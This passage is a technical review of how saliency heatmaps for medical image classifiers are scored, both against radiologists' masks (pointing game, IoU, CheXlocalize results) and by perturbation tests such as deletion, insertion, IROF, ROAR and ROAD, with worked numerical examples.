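In the example, the 20 brightest pixels are all inside the mask, so the map scores a hit whether the threshold keeps 280 pixels or 140. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, which introduced the pointing game, describes it as a fairer way to compare different kinds of map because it needs little processing. But the score depends only on the brightest point, so a map with one bright pixel on the lesion scores a hit even if a large area of the other lung is nearly as bright.

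The original version also counted a hit if the point fell within 15 pixels of the object, to allow for maps that were only 7 pixels across before enlargement. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses the same margin. The margin makes little difference for a large object in a photograph, but it turns a round nodule 20 pixels across into a target 50 pixels across, with more than six times the area.

Energy in mask uses every value in the map:

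energy in mask = Σ L(p) over pixels in M / Σ L(p) over all pixels

In the example, this is 60/148, or 0.41. *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed the measure using bounding boxes and called it the "energy-based pointing game". *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls it relevance mass accuracy and computes it with exact object masks from computer-generated scenes.

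The measure gives higher scores to maps concentrated inside the mask, regardless of how much of the lesion they cover, so a map with all its value on one pixel of the lesion scores 1. Faint background also affects the score. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of the example changes neither the peak nor the ranking of the pixels, but the share of energy in the mask falls to 70/248, or 0.28. Subtracting the minimum during normalisation would undo the change, but dividing by the maximum would not. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) subtracts the minimum before scoring. If a paper doesn't say how it normalised its maps, its scores are hard to compare with those in other papers.

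*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* also defines relevance rank accuracy, the measure that Cedro and Chlebus used. It is the share of the heatmap's N brightest pixels that fall inside the mask, where N is the number of pixels in the mask. In the example, the brightest 100 are the 20 pixels at 1.0 and 80 of the 120 tied at 0.6. If the software breaks ties at random, the average score is 0.60. The maximum score is 1 for every lesion because the selected region is always the same size as the mask. However, that size comes from the expert's mask, which a doctor looking at a new image wouldn't have.

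The area under the precision-recall curve avoids picking a threshold by using all of them. Arun and colleagues treat each pixel's value as the output of a classifier that decides whether the pixel belongs to the finding. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of pairs of precision and recall. For the example they are:

| Pixels kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
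| 140 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 280 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

One common way to compute the area is to multiply each precision by the gain in recall since the previous row and add up the products, which gives 0.59 here. A random ranking of the pixels would give about 0.10, the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so the same score is further above chance for a small lesion than for a large one.

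The more familiar ROC curve plots recall against the share of pixels outside the mask that the threshold wrongly keeps. The area under it is 0.91 for the example map, which looks much better mostly because 710 of the 900 pixels outside the mask are completely dark and easy to get right. Arun and colleagues chose the precision-recall curve because findings on medical images tend to be small, which leaves many such pixels.

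Both curves depend only on the order of the pixel values, so normalisation doesn't matter unless it creates ties. Neither curve describes any single picture a reader would see, because each picture uses particular colours and a particular cut-off.

### Which images count

Expert masks of a finding exist only for images that show it, so most scores leave out false alarms. *ChestX-ray8* is a partial exception because it reports the average number of false positive boxes alongside accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues also changed the pointing game to include absent classes. They made maps for the network's top five predictions and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was not in the image counted as a hit. The threshold has to be applied before normalisation, which would set every maximum to 1.

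Researchers may score all the images that show the finding, only those the classifier labelled correctly (the true positives), or only those above some level of confidence. For example, a classifier might detect the pneumothorax in 60 of 100 X-rays that show one. If the map's peak falls inside the mask in 45 of those 60 and in 10 of the 40 the classifier missed, the hit rate is 75% on true positives and 55% on all positives. If the classifier is very confident about 20 images and the peak falls inside the mask in 18 of them, a paper could also report 90%.

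Whether to include images where the classifier missed a pneumothorax depends on what the score is for. It makes sense to leave them out when judging the map, since there may have been little for it to show. An estimate of how often a hospital would find the lesion by looking at the map should include them.

Verma and colleagues scored only true positives, which left 49 of 54 images, and did not filter these further by confidence. The three maps they show as examples all come from images with a predicted probability above 0.8, so the examples and the averages are based on different selections of images.

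Scoring only true positives also complicates comparisons between classifiers. If a weak classifier detects only large, obvious lesions, its maps are scored only on those lesions, which are easier to hit. Scoring both classifiers on the images that both got right would remove this advantage.

### Several lesions and several findings

When an image contains more than one lesion, the score depends on how the lesions are handled. Suppose there are two of equal size, one in each lung, and the map covers one of them exactly. The IoU is 0.5 against a combined mask, or 1 and 0 if each lesion is scored separately. The pointing game counts this as a hit, because the map's peak may fall on any annotated instance. *Score-CAM* avoids the problem by using only images with a single bounding box for the class.

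Qiu compares one predicted box per finding with each of the expert's regions in turn. When a finding affects both lungs, one box cannot closely fit the lesion in each lung, so under a strict overlap requirement even a map that covered both lesions exactly would be scored as missing at least one.

Combining masks makes more sense when several kinds of lesion support the same diagnosis. Verma and colleagues had separate masks for four signs of diabetic eye disease, including small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. The Grad-CAM peak fell on a lesion in 6 of 49 images: a haemorrhage in four, a hard exudate in one and a soft exudate in one. With the haemorrhage mask alone, the two peaks on exudates would count as misses, even though exudates are also evidence of the disease.

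The last choice is how to average over findings. A pooled mean gives every box equal weight. The alternative is to score each finding separately and average those scores. ChestX-ray14 has 180 boxes for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and 79 for nodules. If a method located 90 of the first and 8 of the second, the pooled accuracy would be 38% and the mean over the two findings 30%. For CAM on DenseNet-121, Qiu reports 53% pooled and 48% averaged over eight findings, from the same maps and boxes.

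Both averages hide how much accuracy differs between findings. In *ChestX-ray8*, when the required overlap with the predicted box was 0.1, accuracy was 99% for an enlarged heart and 16% for nodules.

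## The case for scoring maps against experts

A doctor who sees a heatmap next to a diagnosis will probably look for the finding in the highlighted area, whatever the map really represents. The main reason for scoring heatmaps against expert masks is therefore to check whether that area is the right place to look.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues created the CheXlocalize masks for *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the founding benchmark of this kind. They note that many large vendors of chest X-ray software already use localisation methods to show doctors where a finding is. A map in the wrong place could make a doctor distrust a correct prediction, or add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. They also say that the effect of heatmaps on users is underexplored, so these harms are plausible but unmeasured.

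Developers often add heatmaps to win trust. Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* that radiologists hesitate to rely on a recommendation unless the reasons for it are clearly explained. But a heatmap could win a doctor's trust even when it is wrong.

Asking clinicians whether the maps look right is a weak check. *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a paper on a chest X-ray network, reports that clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correct predictions and found that 95% matched the expected region of the abnormality completely or partly. "Partly" can cover almost any overlap, and a reviewer who sees the map may find reasons to accept it. Radiologists who outline a lesion without seeing a map can't be swayed by it, and researchers can reuse the outlines to score many methods.

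On this view, a low score is a warning that either the classifier or the map has failed, although the score alone doesn't show which. For example, in Asare's *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a vision transformer called DINOv2-L classified about 95% of the brain MRI test images correctly, but its Grad-CAM peak fell on the tumour in only 1 of 165 images with expert masks. In a sample of 40 images, about 60% of the map's total value lay outside the brain. Yet blacking out everything outside the brain lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

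The map was therefore wrong as a guide to location. The background patches may have carried evidence from the brain, as they can in a transformer, but a reader could not have known that. The comparison with the masks revealed the problem, which could not be seen from the network's accuracy.

This argument assumes only that a map highlighting the wrong area is a problem for the people who use it. It holds even if a high score doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

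### How CheXlocalize works

Saporta and colleagues used the CheXpert test set, which has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference masks by outlining ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists, with 9 to 18 years of experience, then outlined the same findings separately.

The second group provides a human benchmark. An IoU of 0.5 is good if radiologists reach 0.55 against each other's outlines but poor if they reach 0.95. The second group also marked the single most representative point of each finding so that Saporta and colleagues could calculate a human hit rate.

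All the radiologists knew which findings each X-ray showed and only had to locate them, whereas the networks had to detect the findings first. The main comparison uses only true positives, to avoid penalising the maps for classification errors.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4), and Eigen-CAM, occlusion maps, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation on DenseNet-121 only. The last two methods divide the class score among the pixels by passing it back through the network layer by layer. The team chose thresholds with Otsu's method. Tuning them on the 234 validation X-rays instead did not significantly change the comparison with the radiologists.

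### What the benchmark found

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared this combination with the radiologists. In the study's preprint, its mean IoU over the ten findings was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences between averages, so findings where Grad-CAM did well partly offset those where it did badly.

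Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' on five of the ten findings, and its hit rate was significantly lower on seven. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower.

The most striking result is for support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes. The network was excellent at detecting these devices, but its heatmaps located them poorly. Its AUROC was 0.969, meaning it scored a random X-ray with a device above a random X-ray without one about 97% of the time. The heatmaps' IoU was only 0.163 and their hit rate 0.355.

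Many devices are long and thin, so a coarse map can miss one by only a few pixels. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wienholt and colleagues' patch-based classifier reached a hit rate of 0.668 for support devices on the same dataset, even with patches 64 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image.

Grad-CAM also had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or other material), and for consolidation it was more than twice as high. The human hit rate for consolidation was only 0.510, so the two groups of radiologists often disagreed about where it was, and the higher IoU doesn't show that the map was better than a doctor at finding it. Saporta and colleagues point out that radiologists use discretion in drawing boundaries and that training differs between institutions and countries. A broad,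 blurry region may overlap one expert's outline better than a careful outline that follows a different convention. Grad-CAM did not significantly outperform the radiologists on hit rate for any finding.

### Lesion size, shape and the network's confidence

Saporta and colleagues reviewed the maps with a radiologist and saw that the highlighted regions were often too large and did not follow anatomical boundaries. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often merged them into one area.

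They then measured how IoU varied with the lesion's geometry. To describe shape, they fitted the smallest possible rectangle around each lesion. Elongation is the ratio of the rectangle's long side to its short side, and irrectangularity is the share of the rectangle that the lesion leaves empty. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 within each finding and fitted a separate regression for each one:

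| Feature | Change in IoU from the lowest to the highest value |
|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 |
| Elongation | −0.425 |
| Irrectangularity | −0.256 |
| Number of instances | −0.115 (not significant after correction) |

Part of the size effect comes from the ceiling on IoU for oversized regions. Hit rate has no such ceiling but followed the same pattern for size and shape, although small targets are also easier to miss. Because each regression used only one feature, the results can't separate the effects of size and shape. Still, doctors should trust these maps least for small or irregular lesions, which may also be the ones they most want help with.

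IoU was higher when the network was more confident. Across all findings, the rank correlation between predicted probability and IoU was 0.285. For pneumothorax it was 0.734, but that analysis included only 11 images.

Saporta and colleagues suggest that the maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They included the network's errors and emptied the map whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off. An X-ray with a real finding but a probability below the cut-off therefore automatically got an IoU of 0, which created part of the correlation between confidence and IoU. Among true positives, confidence was positively correlated with hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

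### A second test on the same masks

Saporta and colleagues produced the CheXlocalize results with an ensemble, averaging the maps of several trained versions of each network. The best single version had a lower IoU than the ensemble on all ten findings and a lower hit rate on six.

Wienholt and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on the same dataset with a single network, EfficientNetV2-S. Their hit rates, beside the human ones from Saporta and colleagues, show a much larger gap:

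| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.401 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.471 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.246 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.225 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.284 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.325 |

Grad-CAM's mean hit rate here is 54% below the radiologists', compared with 29.4% below in the original study. The method and the masks are the same, so the size of the gap must depend heavily on the classifier and on whether researchers average several maps. No single figure therefore describes how well Grad-CAM localises findings on chest X-rays.

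The figures for individual findings can also be very uncertain. For pneumothorax, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.5.

### Grad-CAM against its variants

If Grad-CAM++ or HiResCAM improved localisation in general, it should score higher than Grad-CAM on most datasets. Studies from 2026 don't show this.

The largest lead for Grad-CAM++ comes from brain MRI. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, report a mean Dice of 0.384 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.248 for Grad-CAM. Other studies found smaller differences or the opposite order:

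| Study | Images | Network | Measure and threshold | Grad-CAM | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguezet and colleagues | Brain MRI, 483 in the test set | InceptionResNetV2 | Dice, best threshold for each image | 0.248 | Grad-CAM++ 0.384 |
| Asare | Brain MRI, 165 | ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | Hit rate, no threshold | 0.255 | Grad-CAM++ 0.230 |
| Asare | Brain MRI, 165 | ViT-L/16 | Hit rate, no threshold | 0.176 | Grad-CAM++ 0.212 |
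| Asare | Brain MRI, 165 | ViT-L/16 | IoU, brightest 20% | 0.025 | Grad-CAM++ 0.019 |
| Wienholt and colleagues | Chest X-ray, 668 in the test set | EfficientNetV2-S | IoU on true positives, threshold tuned for each finding | 0.227 | Grad-CAM++ 0.238 |
| Wienholt and colleagues | Chest X-ray, 668 in the test set | EfficientNetV2-S | Hit rate, no threshold | 0.376 | Grad-CAM++ 0.325 |
| Verma and colleagues | Retina, 49 | DINOv2 | Dice, half of the 99th percentile | 0.126 | HiResCAM 0.126 |
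| Verma and colleagues | Retina, 49 | DINOv2 | Hit rate, no threshold | 0.122 | HiResCAM 0.163 |

For each test image, Nguezet and colleagues tried thresholds that kept between 3% and 30% of the pixels and chose the one with the highest Dice score against the expert mask. The reported score is therefore the best each map could achieve across those thresholds. They also trained the network to segment tumours as well as classify them. They computed the heatmaps from the classification output alone, but both tasks share the same feature maps, so the result may not carry over to classifiers trained only on class labels.

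Their explanation for the lead is also doubtful. They credit the separate weights that Grad-CAM++ gives to each location, but their classifier ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. If the maps came from its last convolutional layer, those weights would have been the same at every location, and the lead would have to come from Grad-CAM++ dropping negative gradients.

Which method scores higher can depend on the network. Asare found that Grad-CAM++ had the higher hit rate on three networks and Grad-CAM had the higher hit rate on the other three. Some of these differences were tiny. On EfficientNetV2-M, Grad-CAM++ hit the tumour in 24 images and Grad-CAM in 23. The gap was much larger on Swin-V2-S, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, where Grad-CAM hit 14 tumours and Grad-CAM++ hit one.

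These scores may also be weak evidence about new patients. Asare searched for near-duplicates and for patients who appeared in both the training and the test images. Only 6 of the 165 images with masks had neither problem.

The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher, even on the same maps. On ViT-L/16, another of Asare's transformers, Grad-CAM++ had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM but a lower IoU. In the chest X-ray study, Grad-CAM++ had the lower hit rate and the higher IoU.

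The ranking of methods can also depend on the type of lesion. Verma and colleagues found nearly identical Dice scores for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM when they combined all the signs of diabetic eye disease into one mask. With a separate mask for each type, Grad-CAM had the higher Dice for haemorrhages (0.078 against 0.067) and HiResCAM for hard exudates (0.081 against 0.050). HiResCAM also had more hits (8 against 6), but neither the difference in hit rate nor the difference in overall Dice was statistically significant.

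Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ can give very different maps for the same network, so they are not interchangeable. But a paper that finds Grad-CAM++ better on one network and one dataset provides little reason to prefer it elsewhere. Researchers who need a map for a particular classifier would do better to test both methods on that classifier, using some expert masks to choose the method and others to compute the final score.

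### Overlap or hits

People who agree that maps should match expert masks can still disagree about how to measure the match. The objection to IoU is that it penalizes boundary disagreements that also occur between experts. The CheXlocalize radiologists, for example, agreed on where four findings were but differed over their exact outlines. Their hit rate was above 0.9 for pneumothorax, enlarged heart, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest) and support devices, but their highest mean IoU for any finding was 0.720, for enlarged heart.

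If a heatmap only needs to direct a doctor's attention, the hit rate seems to suit that purpose better. Saporta and colleagues say it better captures "diagnostic attention", but they recommend reporting both measures.

The brain MRI results show how misleading IoU can be on its own. For EfficientNetV2-M, Asare reports an IoU of 0.076 between the tumour and the brightest 20% of the Grad-CAM map. That score is very low, but it is close to the highest possible mean of about 0.08, because the average tumour filled only 1.6% of the image. To score this close to the maximum, the highlighted regions must have covered more than 90% of the total tumour area. Some of this coverage may be due to position, since a fifth of the image can take in much of the central brain. Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM had the same IoU on this network, probably because all three methods were close to the maximum.

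This is a difficulty for the warning argument, because someone who saw only the IoU would conclude that the map had missed the tumour, when the main problem was that the chosen region was twelve times too large.

The hit rate for the same maps was 14%, so the brightest point was usually outside the tumour, even though the larger bright region nearly always contained it. A doctor who looked only at the brightest point would often look in the wrong place.

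Larger lesions inflate both the IoU and the hit rate. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on 500 endoscopy images of polyps, which on average filled 15.4% of the image. With the same 20% rule, the IoU was 0.396 for ResNet50 and 0.350 for a vision transformer, and the hit rates were 86.8% and 72.8%. But the share of the map's value inside the lesion was 3.6 times the chance level for ResNet50 on polyps and 5.3 times for EfficientNetV2-M on brain tumours, so the higher IoU and hit rates on polyps don't mean that Grad-CAM works several times better in the bowel than in the brain.

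The polyp study also shows that measures can disagree for reasons other than small samples. The peak of ResNet50's map was on the polyp significantly more often than the peak of the transformer's. But the transformer's maps had slightly more of their total value inside the polyp (57.5% against 55.3%), and this difference was also significant. ResNet50's maps are the better choice for someone who wants a single point to look at.

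Researchers also disagree about which images to count. Wienholt and colleagues prefer an average IoU that includes false positives and false negatives, because a doctor most needs reliable feedback when the classifier is wrong. Their own patch maps scored highest by this measure, at 0.069, compared with 0.052 for Grad-CAM and 0.054 for Grad-CAM++. On true positives alone, the patch maps scored 0.168, lower than both Grad-CAM methods.

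The patch maps came out ahead on the broader average because they produced fewer false alarms and misses, not because they fitted the lesions more closely. A false alarm or a miss always has an IoU of 0, so dividing the broader average by the true-positive average gives a rough estimate of the share of cases that were true positives. This share is about 23% for Grad-CAM and 41% for the patch maps. Making fewer of these errors is useful in a hospital, but it has more to do with detection than with the quality of an explanation.

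Scores that count hits also depend on the experts. In the study by Wienholt and colleagues, Grad-CAM's 0.516 for consolidation matches the radiologists' own result, so it is about as high a score as the reference can support. Its 0.376 for an enlarged heart is far below the human 0.972. Without the human figures, the first score would look moderately good and the second only somewhat worse.

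## The case for testing maps by changing the image or the model

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an image produced a classifier's score. The radiologist who drew the expert mask knows where the finding is but not what the classifier used, so the mask cannot show whether the heatmap is correct. People who take this view want to change the image or the classifier's weights and check whether the output or the map responds as it should.

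Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the argument in *RISE* with a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but scoring it against a box around the car penalises it. They conclude that such scores measure only how closely an explanation matches what people marked as important.

### Which part failed

Saporta and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own CheXlocalize scores. They imagine two classifiers with perfect accuracy, one that looks at the finding and one that relies on something else in the image. They also imagine two explanation methods, one that shows what a classifier uses and one that doesn't. By their reasoning, the four combinations score as follows:

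| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the finding | High | Low |
| Classifier uses a shortcut | Low | Low |

Three of the four combinations give a low score, so a low score alone doesn't show what failed. Saporta and colleagues worry most about the top right case, where a hospital rejects a sound classifier because of a bad map.

A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the table suggests, because an unfaithful map can still cover the finding. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. Guided backpropagation, a method that traces the score back to the pixels and discards negative signals, can still highlight the dog because it partly reconstructs the input image. Similarly, a map that brightens wherever tissue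 is conspicuous could land on a large lesion even if the classifier had relied on a drain. Both cells in the right-hand column can therefore contain high scores.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested how the overlap between heatmaps and masks relates to a classifier's use of shortcuts. They used chest X-rays, which can be taken from front to back or from back to front. In one experiment, 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one of these views, and the test images reversed this pattern, so a classifier that relied on the view to predict pneumonia would do badly on the test.

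They compared ordinary training with methods that use experts' boxes to discourage the network from relying on the rest of the image. One of these, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the box. Another, ActDiff, penalises changes in the network's internal representation when the pixels outside the box are shuffled. The overlap scores use as many of the map's top pixels as the box contains:

| Training | AUROC | IoU, input gradient | IoU, Integrated Gradients | IoU, occlusion |
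|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff, with the shortcut | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GradMask, with the shortcut | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, without the shortcut | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Choosing between the first two classifiers by overlap would have favored the first, which did much worse than chance. Training with GradMask raised the gradient map's overlap to the level of the classifier trained without the shortcut, but the GradMask classifier's predictions were no better than chance.

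Overlap was still somewhat informative in this study, because with ordinary training all three kinds of map overlapped the boxes more when there was no shortcut to learn. GradMask also trains the gradients directly, so the gradient map's improvement is unsurprising. The study didn't include Grad-CAM. Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may sometimes have a cause with no specific location in the image. The imaging view, like scanner noise, is one such cause.

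### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes the pixels a map ranks highest and records how the classifier responds. As Petsiuk and colleagues describe it, the software records the class probability for the original image, then replaces pixels with a constant value in order of rank, recording the probability after each step, until it has replaced them all. It then plots probability against the fraction of the image removed. A small area under this curve is good because it means the probability fell early.

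Suppose an X-ray consists of four equal regions containing a chest drain, a rim of air, the heart and the other lung, and the classifier relies mostly on the drain. Map 1 ranks the drain first and the air second, and Map 2 reverses the two. Both rank the heart third and the other lung last.

| Regions removed | Probability, map 1 | Probability, map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
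| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area for map 1 of

0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) = 0.24

The same calculation for map 2 gives 0.37. Map 1 does better on this test, even though its peak lies outside the expert's outline of the air and map 2's peak lies inside it.

Insertion does the reverse, starting with a blurred copy of the image and restoring the top-ranked pixels first. The software records how quickly the probability rises, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Suppose the probability starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.70 with only the drain restored, 0.15 with only the air, 0.85 with two or three regions, and 0.90 with all four. The areas are then 0.72 for map 1 and 0.58 for map 2.

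Both tests can show that a region matters to this classifier on this image, but if the region holds both a drain and a rim of air, they can't show what in it mattered. They can also miss redundant evidence. If either the drain or the air alone were enough to keep the probability at 0.90, removing one would not change the probability, and a correct map would look wrong at the first step.

The shape of a map affects the scores too. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion gives better scores to maps that mark important regions sharply, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out maps. It prefers deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it.

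Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.123 and an insertion area of 0.677 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Their own method, RISE, did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. But RISE makes its maps by covering random parts of the image and recording the class probability. The tests do something similar, which may explain some of its lead.

### Removing whole regions

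Removing single pixels is a weak test because their neighbours carry much the same information. *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) therefore removes segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels grouped by a standard algorithm. It ranks the segments by their average map value, replaces them one at a time with the dataset's mean colour, and divides the class score after each replacement by the original score. The IROF score (iterative removal of features) is the area above the resulting curve, averaged over images, so higher is better. If the four regions in the example were segments, map 1 would score 1 − 0.244/0.90 = 0.73 and map 2 would score 0.59.

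IROF and pixel deletion can give conflicting results. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that a map may find the few pixels that disturb the network most without identifying the most important regions. Such a map scores well on deletion but badly on IROF. IROF has a further problem in medical images, where a thin rim of air may share a segment with healthy lung, so that removing the segment removes both.

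Rieger and Hansen also tried IROF on a network that classifies skin lesions. Grad-CAM scored 35.2 and random removal 19.2. A Sobel filter, which marks edges in the image without using the network, scored 30.3, higher than Integrated Gradients (29.2), plain input gradients (25.7) and LIME (23.2), which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images.

So a method that never used the classifier achieved most of Grad-CAM's advantage over random removal. Edges in a skin photograph probably lie where the lesion is, and the network probably uses the lesion. A good IROF score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless it clearly beats the score of a control that doesn't use the classifier.

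### Occlusion maps as a reference

Another approach compares the heatmap with a second map made by direct experiment. To make an occlusion map, Viviano and colleagues divided each X-ray into a 15×15 grid, set one square at a time to zero, and recorded how much the logits changed. After averaging a Grad-CAM map within each of the same squares, one can use a rank correlation to measure how similarly the two maps order the squares.

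In the four-region example, suppose removing each region on its own lowers the probability by 0.60 for the drain, 0.10 for the air, 0.02 for the heart and 0.01 for the other lung. Map 1 has a rank correlation of 1 with this occlusion map. Map 2 has a correlation of 0.8 even though it puts the wrong region first, because it orders the two unimportant regions correctly. On a real X-ray, most squares have little effect, so a correlation over all of them can be an even weaker measure of how well a map ranks the few that matter.

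An occlusion map isn't a ground truth either, so if it disagrees with a Grad-CAM map, the occlusion map may be the wrong one. Hiding one square may not change the model's output if the drain is still visible in the next square. The result also depends on the size of the square. In the ImageNet tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, a sliding-window occlusion map had a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM on the same ResNet-50, 0.142 against 0.123.

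### The objection from unnatural images

The main objection to all these tests is that replacing part of the lung with a grey square produces an image unlike any real X-ray. A classifier that has never seen such an image may give a strange output because of the square, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

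The choice of replacement value can even reverse the ranking of two maps. Air looks black on an X-ray, so painting the drain black may create something that resembles a pneumothorax. Suppose that in the four-region example, covering the drain with a black square lowers the probability only to 0.72, and covering the air lowers it to 0.60. Covering both lowers it to 0.50, covering three regions to 0.45, and covering all four to 0.40. The deletion areas become 0.58 for map 1 and 0.55 for map 2, so map 2, which ranks the drain second, now scores better, although the classifier is the same.

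The fill also affects the results of real tests. Rieger and Hansen checked on forty images whether IROF could distinguish a gradient map from random removal. It could when the fill was the mean colour (p = 0.0000036), but the difference was not significant when the fill was black (p = 0.12). Petsiuk and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, noting that an oval region pasted onto a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier. They use a blurred background for insertion to reduce this risk, but constant values for deletion, because a classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

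### Retraining and better fills

Hooker and colleagues respond to the objection with ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and train new networks on the altered images. The maps are good if the new networks' accuracy falls sharply. Because these networks are trained on images containing the fill, the fill itself should no longer cause errors.

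They checked this on artificial data with sixteen features, four of them informative. When the features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, accuracy fell early in the test without retraining, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until informative features were removed.

However, ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps describe. Suppose a classifier relies on drains and its maps correctly mark them. Once the drains are removed from the training images, the new network may learn to detect the air instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give a faithful map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal. ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Rieger and Hansen estimated that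 running it on all the methods in their comparison would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on the outlines of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For one explanation method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A retrained network can therefore stay accurate by using the shape of the removed area, which makes the map look worse than it is.

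An alternative called ROAD (remove and debias) makes the removed pixels harder for the network to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that the network can't recognise the pattern.

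ROAD's fill, which averages neighbouring pixels, made the results much more consistent. A good map should do well whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first, but with a constant fill and retraining, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 with the most important pixels removed first), so ROAD skips the retraining and takes about 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.61, however, the rankings under the two orders can still differ considerably, including on which map is best. Over a large area such as an enlarged heart, averaging neighbours would also produce a smooth patch that doesn't look like a normal chest.

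Blurry maps still have an advantage under both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before running the tests. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. This is probably because removing one compact region destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. When they removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained, accuracy was 71% with single pixels removed and 28% with one rectangle removed.

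Grad-CAM maps are already coarse, and Song and colleagues found no clear effect from blurring them further. But the coarseness may help Grad-CAM in comparisons with pixel-level methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, and that smoothing the maps from that method closed the gap. A fair test of Grad-CAM would include a control map that is equally smooth but ignores the classifier.

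Despite this objection, I think these studies support using removal scores to compare maps of similar smoothness on the same classifier, provided the ranking holds across several fills and both orders of removal.

### Changing the weights

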